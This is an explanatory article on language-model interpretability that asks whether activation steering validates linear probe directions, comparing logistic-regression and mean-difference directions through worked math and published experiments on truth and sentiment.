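# Does steering confirm a probe direction built from the same contrast data?

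## What does steering along a probe direction test?

Linear probing and activation steering are methods for studying a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and output. A probe uses the activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. Researchers often find a direction that separates true from false statements, shift the activations along it, and treat the resulting change in output as confirmation that the direction represents truth.

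Probing and steering both work on activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a vector of numbers, usually several thousand of them, called an activation. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so an activation in the middle of the stack is the sum of what the earlier layers computed for that token. A direction is a vector in the same space. Many researchers suspect that models store at least some concepts as directions, so that an activation lies further along a concept's direction when the concept is more strongly present.

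In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used short statements about cities to look for a probe direction for truth in the LLaMA-2 models. Their experiment is a simple example of the whole procedure.

### From paired statements to a steered output

Marks and Tegmark took a list of the world's cities, kept those with more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognised countries, and dropped city-states and cities that share a name. For each city they generated one true and one false statement from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". Two sets of texts like these, which researchers intend to differ in one property, are contrast data. Any other property that also differs between the sets is a confound. If they had drawn the false countries uniformly, statements ending in "China" might have been true more often than not, and a probe could have scored well from the last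 word alone. To avoid this, they drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared among the true statements.

Marks and Tegmark next had to choose which activations to use, since a model produces one at every layer for every token. They ran the model on a prompt ending in a true statement (Toronto is in Canada) and stored the activations. Then they ran it on the same prompt with a false statement (Chicago is in Canada) and swapped in the stored activations one at a time, measuring how far each swap moved the model from answering "FALSE" towards answering "TRUE". Swaps over the statement's last word and the full stop had a large effect. They guessed that the model gathers information about the whole statement there, and in the 13-billion-parameter model they used the activation over the full stop at layer 15.

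Researchers commonly turn these activations into a direction in one of two ways. The simpler is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. The result is called the mean difference, mass-mean or difference-in-means direction. The other is logistic regression, which fits one weight per entry of the activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label as well as possible. The vector of weights is the direction. Logistic regression accounts for how activations vary among statements with the same label, which the mean difference ignores, so the two directions generally differ. To use either direction as a linear probe, researchers take its dot product with a new activation and treat a high score as a prediction of "true".

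A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples without finding anything general, so researchers usually check its accuracy on held-out texts. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of the statements and tested on the remaining 20%. Other papers report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on quite different material. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-four, classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy, which is hard to explain by memorised examples.

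To steer the model as it processes a new text, the researcher replaces an activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* sets the strength. The later layers then compute from the altered activation. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it once to the average false activation gives the same probe score as the average true activation. The mean difference needs no rescaling, because adding it to the average false activation gives the average true activation.

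Marks and Tegmark steered on prompts about Spanish vocabulary. Each prompt held two example statements with their labels, then a new statement and the words "This statement is:". They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", and the steering effect is the change in that difference. They reported it as a normalized indirect effect, which is the share of the normal gap between true and false statements that steering closes. For example, if the measure averages +0.5 on true statements and −0.5 on false ones, steering that raises the false ones to +0.27 has an effect of 0.77. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the mean-difference vector from the city statements to false statements about Spanish vocabulary gave an effect of 0.77, and subtracting it from true ones gave 0.90. The vector therefore closed most of the gap in both directions on a topic it was not built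 from.

The size of a steering effect depends on the steering strength, and stronger steering disturbs more than the intended property. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore compare directions at strengths that produce the same amount of side effect, which they measure as the change in the model's next-token predictions after neutral, unrelated sentences. Without a control like this, one direction can look better than another only because it perturbs the model more.

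### Why accuracy was not enough

Probing is older than steering, and for some years researchers drew fairly confident conclusions from probe accuracy alone. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes the problem with this. A probe is trained separately from the model, on activations already collected, and the model's own task plays no part. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on whether or how the model's later layers use the information.

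Activations can contain unused information for ordinary reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built training data in which a linguistic property could not help with the model's task, trained models on it, and then probed for the property. The probes still recovered it, and they predicted it considerably better than chance even when it was distributed as random noise. Models with smaller internal representations retained less of this unused information, which suggests that networks with a lot of spare capacity, such as present-day language models, keep information they don't use.

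To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers changed the activations and checked whether the output changed too. The early results disagreed. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a subject and its verb were singular or plural, then used the probe to adjust the model's activations. The model's general performance barely changed, but it did better on sentences designed to test agreement, and the researchers concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues (2021) instead deleted from the activations whatever linear probes could find about properties such as parts of speech. High probe accuracy did not reliably predict a large drop in performance after the deletion. So probes sometimes find features a model uses, but their accuracy isn't enough to tell when they have.

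Steering became a common way to test whether a probe direction plays a causal role in a large language model. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between token positions, and the best probe told true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy. Probe accuracy was 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of LLaMA-7B's own answers. They then pushed the activations of the most accurate heads in the "truthful" direction at every step of generation. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Informativeness matters because a model can be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" every time,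 and stronger pushes did produce more such answers. Li and colleagues remarked that the truth directions in earlier work might be merely correlated with the model's processing of truth, and they set out to explore how causal their own were. They did not claim to understand what the push does inside the model.

Marks and Tegmark use stronger language, calling their steering result "causal evidence" in their abstract. They combine it with visualisations and the transfer of probes between datasets to support their conclusion that large enough models represent truth linearly.

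*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most explicit rationale for steering. It argues that reading a direction off activations, however accurately, gives evidence only of correlation. Manipulation, which means stimulating or suppressing the activity along the direction, is meant to establish causation. Two further kinds of experiment remove the activity to test whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and restore it after removal to test whether it is sufficient. The paper also argues that reading methods which allow effective control deserve more trust "due to the causal nature of the evidence". Most of its own experiments test correlation or use manipulation.

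In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to models that take images. They warn that probes often find features with no causal relevance, and say that concluding a model *uses* a direction requires showing that the direction affects its outputs. They probed LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about pictures, for the category of the object shown. To steer it, they averaged activations over the images of one category, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference while the model processed a picture. When they steered towards "pizza", the model described a photograph of hay bales on a farm as a picnic, a specific change that kept the outdoor setting.

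In two of these studies, the researchers steered with a different vector from the one they used for classification. Rajaram and colleagues classified images with a trained linear classifier and steered with differences of means. Li and colleagues chose attention heads by the accuracy of trained probes, then in most experiments steered along the difference of means. The accuracy figure and the steering effect therefore belong to different directions, although the researchers derived both from the same labelled data and gave them the same name.

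### Decodable, effective, representing

Three claims tend to run together in this literature, and they need different evidence.

A property is *decodable* along a direction if an activation's dot product with that direction predicts the label on texts the probe was not trained on. Held-out accuracy directly tests this relationship between activations and labels.

A direction is *effective* if adding a multiple of it to the activations changes a chosen output measure in the expected way. Steering tests this directly, but only for the prompts, layer, strength and measure used.

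A direction *represents* the named concept if moving along it changes that concept in the model's later computation, rather than something correlated with it. For the city statements, this would mean that a push along the direction affects later computation as a change in the statement's truth would. No single number measures this. Testing it requires identifying what else the direction might represent and finding cases where those alternatives differ from the named concept.

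Experiments in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggest that trained probes routinely pick up predictive structure along directions with little influence on the output. A direction can also influence the output strongly even when probes trained on the same data classify poorly. Marks and Tegmark built one set of texts with no factual content, in which the last token was either a likely or an unlikely continuation. Probes trained on these texts were poor at sorting true statements from false ones across the study's datasets, yet the mean difference from the same texts changed the model's true-or-false verdicts substantially.

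Steering can show that a direction is effective without showing that it represents the concept it is named for. Marks and Tegmark say that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from close relatives such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". A model that tracked only what most people believe would put Sevastopol in Ukraine and Baghdad outside China just as reliably, and a push along its "commonly believed" direction could produce the same change from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that directions researchers label as correctness or safety follow the probability the model already gives to each answer. In their experiments with a small Gemma model, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers was effective, but "correctness" is a poor description of what it did, because it favoured whichever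 answer the model already leaned towards, right or wrong.

Steering is a weak test of what a probe direction represents when the probe and the steering vector come from the same texts. Marks and Tegmark, for example, used true and false statements about cities for both. If the true statements are also more familiar to the model, both the probe and the vector can pick up familiarity as well as truth. Testing the probe on a held-out fifth of the statements doesn't fix this, because they were made from the same template and list of countries. Steering on new prompts helps more. Marks and Tegmark did this with Spanish vocabulary, but their vector still came from the city statements, and a correct translation is also likely to be more familiar than a wrong one. If steering changes the model's output, then the true and false statements differ in some way that affects the output, but the researchers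 chose to label that difference "truth", and steering doesn't rule out other labels that fit the same texts.

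## Why do logistic regression and the mean difference give different directions?

Logistic regression and the mean difference can start from the same labelled activations and give directions more than 70 degrees apart, even with no confound and no fitting mistake. A good classifier uses some of its weights to cancel the variation among texts that share a label, and the mean difference ignores that variation.

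### The two formulas

With *μ*₁ for the average activation of the texts that have the property and *μ*₀ for that of the rest, the mean difference is

Δ*μ* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀.

The within-class covariance *Σ* is a square matrix with one row and one column for each entry of the activation. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the average product of the deviations in entries *i* and *j*, where each activation's deviation is measured from the average of its own class. The diagonal holds each entry's variance, and an off-diagonal cell is positive when two entries tend to rise and fall together among texts with the same label.

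The average scores that a probe *w* gives the two classes differ by *w*·Δ*μ*, and the scores within a class have variance *w*ᵀ*Σw*. Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to a 1936 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher, picks the *w* that makes the squared gap as large as possible relative to this variance. The solution is the discriminant direction,

*w* = *Σ*⁻¹Δ*μ*,

where *Σ*⁻¹ is the inverse of *Σ*. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the parts of Δ*μ* that lie where same-label activations spread widely and enlarges the parts that lie where they spread little.

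Under ideal conditions, logistic regression gives the same direction. It models the log-odds of the label as a linear function of the activation *h*. Suppose the activations in each class are Gaussian, with different means but the same covariance *Σ*. The log density of a class with mean *μ* is then −½(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*) plus a constant. Subtracting one class's log density from the other's cancels the quadratic terms, because the classes share *Σ*, and leaves *h*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹Δ*μ* plus a constant. The true log-odds are therefore linear in *h* with weights *Σ*⁻¹Δ*μ*, and logistic regression approaches those weights as the data grow. These weights also give the highest possible AUROC for separating the two classes.

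Real probes often have far too little data for this. An activation has several thousand entries, but the contrast data may hold only a few hundred texts. With fewer texts than entries, some linear boundary will almost always separate the training classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Scaling up the weights then always improves the fit, so researchers add a penalty on their size. As the penalty goes to zero, the weights grow and nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary. The direction then approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, which leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. Sadeghi and Becker obtained their results with a version of the discriminant formula, and they mention this limit as a reason the results may not carry over exactly to trained probes.

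When the sample is small, the estimated *Σ* in the discriminant formula has no inverse, because the sample contains no within-class variation in most directions. Adding a constant to the diagonal of the estimate, a kind of ridge penalty, makes it invertible.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has just two entries, *x* and *y*. On average *x* is 2 higher in texts with the property, and *y* has the same average in both classes, so Δ*μ* = (2, 0). Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The inverse of this *Σ* has 1/0.36 on the diagonal and −0.8/0.36 off it, which gives

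*Σ*⁻¹Δ*μ* = (5.6, −4.4), proportional to (1, −0.8).

The cosine between this direction and Δ*μ* is 1/√1.64, or about 0.78, an angle of 39 degrees.

The discriminant puts a lot of weight on *y*, even though *y* alone is useless for classification (its AUROC is 0.5). It does so because *x* and *y* vary together among texts with the same label, so *y* can be used to estimate how much of *x* is noise. If *y* is 1 above its average, *x* is likely to be about 0.8 above its class average for reasons unrelated to the label. Subtracting 0.8*y* from *x* removes this shared variation.

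Scoring by *x* alone, as the mean difference does, gives a gap of 2 between the class means and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Scoring by the discriminant, *x* − 0.8*y*, leaves the gap at 2 but reduces the variance to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.6. For Gaussian scores with equal spread, the AUROC, which is the share of pairs from opposite classes ranked correctly, is Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The AUROC is therefore about 0.92 along Δ*μ* and 0.99 along the discriminant.

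Steering with the same vector, (1, −0.8), lowers *y* by 0.8 for every unit that it raises *x*, although the classes don't differ in *y*. If the average activation without the property is at (0, 0) and the average with it is at (2, 0), moving from the first average along the discriminant until *x* reaches 2 leads to (2, −1.6). Only about 3% of the activations with the property are that far or farther from their class average, relative to the spread in *Σ*. Whatever the later layers compute from *y* will also change.

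Matching probe scores, as Marks and Tegmark did when they set their steering strengths, causes a different shortfall. Adding (1.22, −0.98) to the average activation without the property raises its discriminant score to that of the average with the property. But *x* has then moved only 61% of the way, and the change in *y* supplies the rest of the score. The percentage is the square of the cosine between the two directions, in any number of dimensions. A probe direction with a cosine of 0.3 to Δ*μ* would cover only 9% of the mean difference by the time its score had moved from one class average to the other. How much this affects the model's output depends on how the later layers process each part of the added vector, which only steering experiments can measure.

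### An interfering feature

Marks and Tegmark explain the weakness of logistic regression with a drawing of hypothetical data that has much the same structure. Truth lies along one direction, and another feature, which varies independently of truth, lies along a second direction that isn't at right angles to the first. Because the two directions overlap, a change in the other feature also shifts an activation slightly along the truth direction, which makes true and false statements harder to tell apart. Logistic regression reduces this interference by turning the probe away from the other feature, so the probe classifies better but no longer points along the truth direction.

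The mean difference recovers the truth direction here. If the other feature is equally common among true and false statements, it contributes equally to both class averages, so subtracting one average from the other removes it.

The two-dimensional example fits this description. A covariance of 0.8 arises if truth lies along (1, 0), the other feature lies along (1, 1), and both entries have a little independent noise. The discriminant (1, −0.8) makes an 84-degree angle with (1, 1), so its score barely responds to the other feature. Without the independent noise, the angle would be exactly 90 degrees.

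Marks and Tegmark suggest that overlapping directions may be typical of deep networks, citing the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and most features will interfere with some others.

They build two probes from the mean difference. The plain version uses Δ*μ* itself. The corrected version multiplies it by *Σ*⁻¹, which gives the discriminant, and they recommend it only for texts drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The restriction makes sense because *Σ* describes how the other features happened to vary in one dataset. If *x* and *y* in the example were uncorrelated in a new set of texts, the AUROC of (1, −0.8) would drop from 0.99 to 0.87. With a covariance of −0.8, it would drop to 0.80. The mean difference would score 0.92 in all three cases.

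### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the brain processes something. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish two vectors that people tend to confuse. A *filter* is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the recording channels, and a *pattern* describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel.

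Their simplest case has two channels. One records the brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), since the heartbeat channel contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used the filter to locate the signal would wrongly treat both sites as equally important.

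Haufe and colleagues also simulated recordings from a grid of 64 channels, with a weak signal, a much stronger distractor and some noise. They trained logistic regression with and without penalties, and the resulting filters' correlation with the true pattern ranged from 0.44 to 0.76. Every filter put large weights on a corner of the grid where only the distractor was active. These weights were stable enough over repeated simulations that they would have passed a significance test. A large, reproducible weight is therefore no evidence that the classes differ in that channel.

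Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the data converts it into its pattern. In the simulations, this raised the correlation with the true pattern to between 0.96 and 0.99. It works because the product gives the covariance between each channel and the filter's score. A channel that the filter uses only to cancel noise has a large weight but little or no covariance with the score.

Applied to the discriminant, the conversion gives back the mean difference. The covariance needed here is the total covariance, computed over all texts regardless of label. If *π* is the share of texts that have the property, then

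*Σ*ₜₒₜₐₗ = *Σ* + *π*(1 − *π*) Δ*μ* Δ*μ*ᵀ,

because activations vary both within the classes and between their means. Multiplying the discriminant by the within-class part gives *ΣΣ*⁻¹Δ*μ* = Δ*μ*. Multiplying it by the between-class part gives Δ*μ* again, times the number *π*(1 − *π*) Δ*μ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹Δ*μ*. Adding the two,

*Σ*ₜₒₜₐₗ *Σ*⁻¹Δ*μ* = (1 + *π*(1 − *π*) Δ*μ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹Δ*μ*) Δ*μ*.

The bracket is a positive number, so the result points exactly along Δ*μ*. In the two-dimensional example with equal classes, *Σ*ₜₒₜₐₗ has rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0), which has no weight on *y*.

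So the discriminant is a filter and the mean difference is its pattern, which is how a change of class appears in the activations on average. Steering adds a vector to the activation, which is a reason to expect the mean difference to steer better. It still might not, because the model's later layers may not respond most strongly to the direction in which the classes differ most.

Haufe and colleagues warn that the identity isn't exact for classifiers with a penalty or with a loss other than squared error, which covers nearly all logistic probes. In practice the discrepancy can be very small. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two models reason step by step through a question. They copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled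 an activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't, and trained penalised logistic probes to predict the label. Across 150 probes (25 tasks, three layers and both models), the pattern computed from the weights had a median cosine of 0.99 with the mean difference.

The weights themselves had a median cosine with the pattern of 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which means an angle of more than 70 degrees. These cosines are still well above chance, since two random directions in a space of four thousand dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The weights also depended more on the choice of training questions than the mean difference did. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between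 them was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen for the weights, against 0.99 for the mean difference. For this reason, they built their steering directions from class means.

### When the directions nearly coincide

The discriminant points along Δ*μ* if the within-class variation is equal in every direction, since *Σ*⁻¹ then only rescales the vector. More generally, it does so whenever Δ*μ* lies along a principal axis of *Σ*. In the two-dimensional example, *x* and *y* would only need to be uncorrelated. The weight on *y* would then be zero, because *y* couldn't help remove the within-class variation in *x*.

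On some contrast data, the two directions are nearly the same. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered with logistic regression weights and checked how far these differ from the mean difference. They instructed each model to respond compassionately or dismissively, and honestly or dishonestly, and averaged the activations over each response. For compassion, the mean cosine between the two directions over all layers was 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. Good steering with the compassion vectors is therefore little evidence that classifier weights make good steering vectors, because they point in almost the same direction as the mean difference.

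Herbster and colleagues attribute the 0.80 to greater overlap between Qwen's honest and dishonest activations, which they say makes the boundary rotate in a way that improves accuracy. The Gaussian formula doesn't predict this, because halving Δ*μ* makes the classes overlap more without changing the direction of *Σ*⁻¹Δ*μ*. Their explanation fits better with the maximum-margin limit. That limit may well be more relevant here, since they had only 50 training scenarios for honesty. If the gap between two classes is much larger than the spread within them, any example of one class differs from any example of the other by roughly Δ*μ*, so the maximum-margin direction has to be close to Δ*μ*. As the gap shrinks, the direction depends more on the positions of the few examples nearest the other class.

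The reason the cosines are so much higher than those of Mehrafarin and Konstas is less clear. Averaging over a whole response removes much of the variation from token to token, whereas Mehrafarin and Konstas used activations at single tokens. Opposite instructions probably also produce a cleaner contrast than the outcome of copying an activation into another run. And many thousands of activations provide far more information about covariance than a hundred do, so a probe trained on them can make more use of that covariance.

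Sadeghi and Becker also found low cosines when they compared directions ranging from a regularised discriminant to the mean difference, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. At the discriminant end, the cosine with Δ*μ* was between 0.25 and 0.46. The best direction reached a held-out AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in all six cases, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark, however, found mean-difference probes about as accurate as logistic regression. But they used the corrected version for texts from the training distribution, and they had written their statements to vary little in anything except truth, which leaves less for a classifier to cancel.

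### If the other feature is correlated with the label

The arguments so far for the mean difference depend on the interfering feature being unrelated to the label. A confound is correlated with the label, so Δ*μ* includes it.

In the two-dimensional example, truth lies along (1, 0) and the other feature along (1, 1). If true statements also average 0.5 higher in the other feature, the mean difference becomes (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (2.5, 0.5), and steering with it raises the other feature along with truth. The discriminant changes much less, from (1, −0.8) to about (1, −0.71), because the other feature still varies a great deal among statements with the same label and the discriminant continues to discount it. In a case like this, the steering vector contains more of the confound than the probe does. Converting the probe into its pattern doesn't help, because the conversion returns Δ*μ* with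 the confound included.

The situation is worse if the other feature follows the label exactly. It then doesn't vary within the classes, so *Σ* contains only the independent noise, which is equal in all directions. The discriminant and the mean difference then point in the same direction, and both contain the full confound. A cosine near 1 between them therefore doesn't show that the direction is free of the confound.

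Haufe and colleagues note that none of the methods they discuss can disentangle correlated signals, and that the data alone cannot show whether two signals correlate naturally or only because of the experiment's design. Marks and Tegmark report such a correlation in the city statements described earlier, where a statement's truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text.

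## Which of the two directions changes model outputs more?

Most researchers who have steered with both directions found that the mean difference changes a model's outputs more than probe weights do, in one experiment by a factor of about five. The size of the gap depends on how strongly they steered along each direction, and the early experiments steered more strongly along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker held the side effect equal and still found that the most accurate truthfulness probes steer weakly. Their results for sentiment are less clear.

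### Steering LLaMA-7B towards truthful answers

Li and colleagues needed a direction for each attention head they steered to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. The trained probe's weights were an obvious candidate, because a step along them raises the probe's own estimate of truthfulness faster than a step of the same length in any other direction. The team compared these weights with the mean difference, a random direction, and a direction from contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that separates paired true and false answers without knowing which is which.

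The directions were computed from one half of the TruthfulQA questions and used to steer on the other half, and then the halves were swapped. Steering shifted each head's activations along the direction by *α* times their standard deviation along it, and the best *α* was searched for separately for each direction. Without steering, the model scored 30.5% on the combined measure of truthful and informative answers. The random direction raised this to 31.2%, contrast-consistent search to 33.4%, the probe weights to 34.8% and the mean difference to 42.3%. The share of truthful answers alone rose from 31.6% to 36.3% with the probe weights and to 45.1% with the mean difference.

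Tuning the strength separately for each direction let each one perform at its best, but it also meant that their side effects differed. On ordinary web text, Li and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. This divergence, which is 0 if steering changes nothing, was 0.06 for the probe weights and 0.27 for the mean difference.

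For small steering strengths, the divergence grows with the square of the strength. By this measure, steering along the mean difference was about √(0.27/0.06) ≈ 2.1 times as strong as steering along the probe direction, and it gained 2.7 times as much over the unsteered model (11.8 points against 4.3). If gains were proportional to strength, the mean difference would have gained about 5.6 points at the probe's divergence of 0.06, reducing its lead from 7.5 points to about 1.3.

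This conversion is rough. A divergence of 0.27 isn't small, and Li and colleagues found that the combined score rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. They had already chosen the best strength for the probe weights, so steering harder along them would probably have scored worse. The model could be steered harder along the mean difference, which is a practical advantage even if that direction gains only slightly more per unit of side effect.

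### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark tested steering on Spanish vocabulary, using directions built from several sets of true and false statements. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the normalized indirect effect, which is the share of the normal output gap that steering closes. The first number is for pushing false statements towards "TRUE", and the second is for pushing true statements towards "FALSE".

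| Statements used for the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negated versions | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |

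In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference has the larger effect in every row of the results table, whether steering from false to true or from true to false. Classification accuracy can't explain the gap, because both kinds of probe classified the statements about Spanish vocabulary about equally well. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones in the training data even made the probes more accurate on Spanish vocabulary while reducing the steering effect of both directions, which surprised Marks and Tegmark.

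The two directions' effects differ much less in the 70-billion-parameter model. When the two numbers in each pair are averaged, logistic regression is slightly ahead for the city statements (0.77 against 0.74) and the mean difference is ahead in the other rows. When the researchers pushed true statements towards "FALSE", every direction in the table closed at least 89% of the gap. Scores this close to the normal maximum can't distinguish an efficient direction from one that is merely good enough. Pushing false statements towards "TRUE" left more room for a difference, and the mean difference led by 0.03 to 0.20. The two directions may also lie closer together in the larger model, which would make their effects more similar even without a ceiling.

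Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these measurements in *MURANO*, a paper that introduces software for experiments of this kind. Using the mean difference from the city statements and their negations in the 13-billion-parameter model, they obtained effects of 0.88 and 0.98, compared with the original 0.85 and 0.97. This confirms that the mean difference has a large effect in this setting. They did not repeat the steering with logistic regression, so the evidence that the mean difference has a larger effect than logistic regression still comes only from the original experiment.

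They added the vector at two token positions around the final full stop, in each of layers 8 to 14. A vector added at one layer is still part of the activation at the next, so the additions build up. Marks and Tegmark also added their vectors to a group of activations. In both experiments, the total shift was probably much larger than a single mean difference.

### How the scaling rule widens the gap

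Under Marks and Tegmark's rule of matching probe scores, the push along the logistic regression direction is shorter than the push along the mean difference. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a push scaled this way covered only a fraction of Δ*μ* equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, derives that fraction from their rule.

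Let *w* be the probe's weights and *cw* the vector that the researchers add. The rule requires the addition to raise the score by the difference between the two class averages:

*w*·(*cw*) = *w*·Δ*μ*, so *cw* = (*w*·Δ*μ* / *w*·*w*) *w*.

The right-hand side is the projection of Δ*μ* onto the probe direction *w*. If *φ* is the angle between *w* and Δ*μ*, this projection has length |Δ*μ*| cos *φ*, and its component along Δ*μ* has length |Δ*μ*| cos² *φ*. For the mean-difference probe, *w* equals Δ*μ*, so the angle is zero and the researchers add the whole of Δ*μ*.

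If the output responds only to movement along Δ*μ*, and in proportion to it, the logistic direction should therefore have cos² *φ* times the effect of the mean difference. One factor of cos *φ* arises because the two directions differ, and the other because the rule shortens the logistic vector. For the city statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, the measured ratios are 0.13/0.77 ≈ 0.17 and 0.19/0.90 ≈ 0.21, which would require cosines of about 0.41 and 0.46. Across all four rows for that model, the required cosines range from 0.41 to 0.73.

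Cosines like these are common, and Mehrafarin and Konstas found lower ones for their logistic probes. The angle and the scaling rule could account for the whole shortfall, even if the model isn't unusually unresponsive to the probe direction. The estimate is crude because the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" level off as the push grows, and the repeated additions make the total push large.

Making the pushes equal in length would narrow the gap but not close it. Under the same assumption, the ratio for the city statements would rise from about 0.2 to between 0.41 and 0.46. The logistic push would have to be more than twice as long as Δ*μ* to move the activation as far along Δ*μ* as the mean-difference push does. It would then also move the activation about twice the length of Δ*μ* at right angles to Δ*μ*, with unknown effects on the model's other computations.

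Comparing the two directions at equal length may not be fair either, because later layers may be very sensitive to a small change in one direction and barely react to a large change in another.

### From the discriminant to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at equal levels of side effects and also test directions between the two endpoints. Earlier work mostly compared two fixed directions. They cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods by Wu and colleagues, as a case where a trained probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well but differed when used for steering.

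Their directions all come from one formula,

*w*_λ ∝ (*Σ* + *λI*)⁻¹Δ*μ*,

where *I* is the identity matrix and the positive number *λ* sets the strength of the ridge penalty. When *λ* is very large, *Σ* hardly matters and the direction is Δ*μ*. When *λ* is small, the direction approaches the discriminant.

The formula divides the component of Δ*μ* along each principal axis of *Σ* by *e* + *λ*, where *e* is the within-class variance along that axis. At intermediate values of *λ*, axes with variance far below *λ* all have nearly the same divisor, so the components along them keep their proportions. Components along axes with variance far above *λ* still shrink relative to these. A fairly large *λ* therefore gives something close to the mean difference, but with smaller components along the noisiest axes. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the direction is (1, −0.8) for *λ* = 0, (1, −0.4)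 for *λ* = 1 and (1, −0.07) for *λ* = 10.

Activations are much larger in Gemma than in LLaMA, so raw values of *λ* aren't comparable between the models. Sadeghi and Becker therefore express *λ* in units of *τ*, the average within-class variance per entry of the activation. They tested 13 values from 0.001*τ* to 1000*τ*, as well as Δ*μ* itself. Because they had fewer texts than activation entries, the lowest values of *λ* leave only the part of Δ*μ* along which the sample has no within-class variation, which isn't quite the discriminant.

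They ran the experiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, at a layer just under halfway through each model. For truthfulness, they took the activation at the last token of a TruthfulQA question followed by a true or false answer. They estimated the directions on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. They measured the steering effect as the change in the difference between the log-likelihoods of the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They steered the model as it continued the opening of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

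They measured the side effect on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, again as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each model and concept, they set the allowed side effect to the divergence that Δ*μ* causes at one modest strength. They then steered along every direction at six strengths and interpolated to find each direction's effect at that level of divergence.

The pushes were gentle, with divergence budgets between 0.0013 and 0.0028. That is roughly a hundredth of the divergence Li and colleagues report for their mean-difference push, although the two groups measured it on different text. At the budget, adding Δ*μ* typically multiplied the probability of the true answer relative to the best false one by about 1.4 in LLaMA and 1.8 in Qwen and Gemma, which may not be enough to change which answer is most probable.

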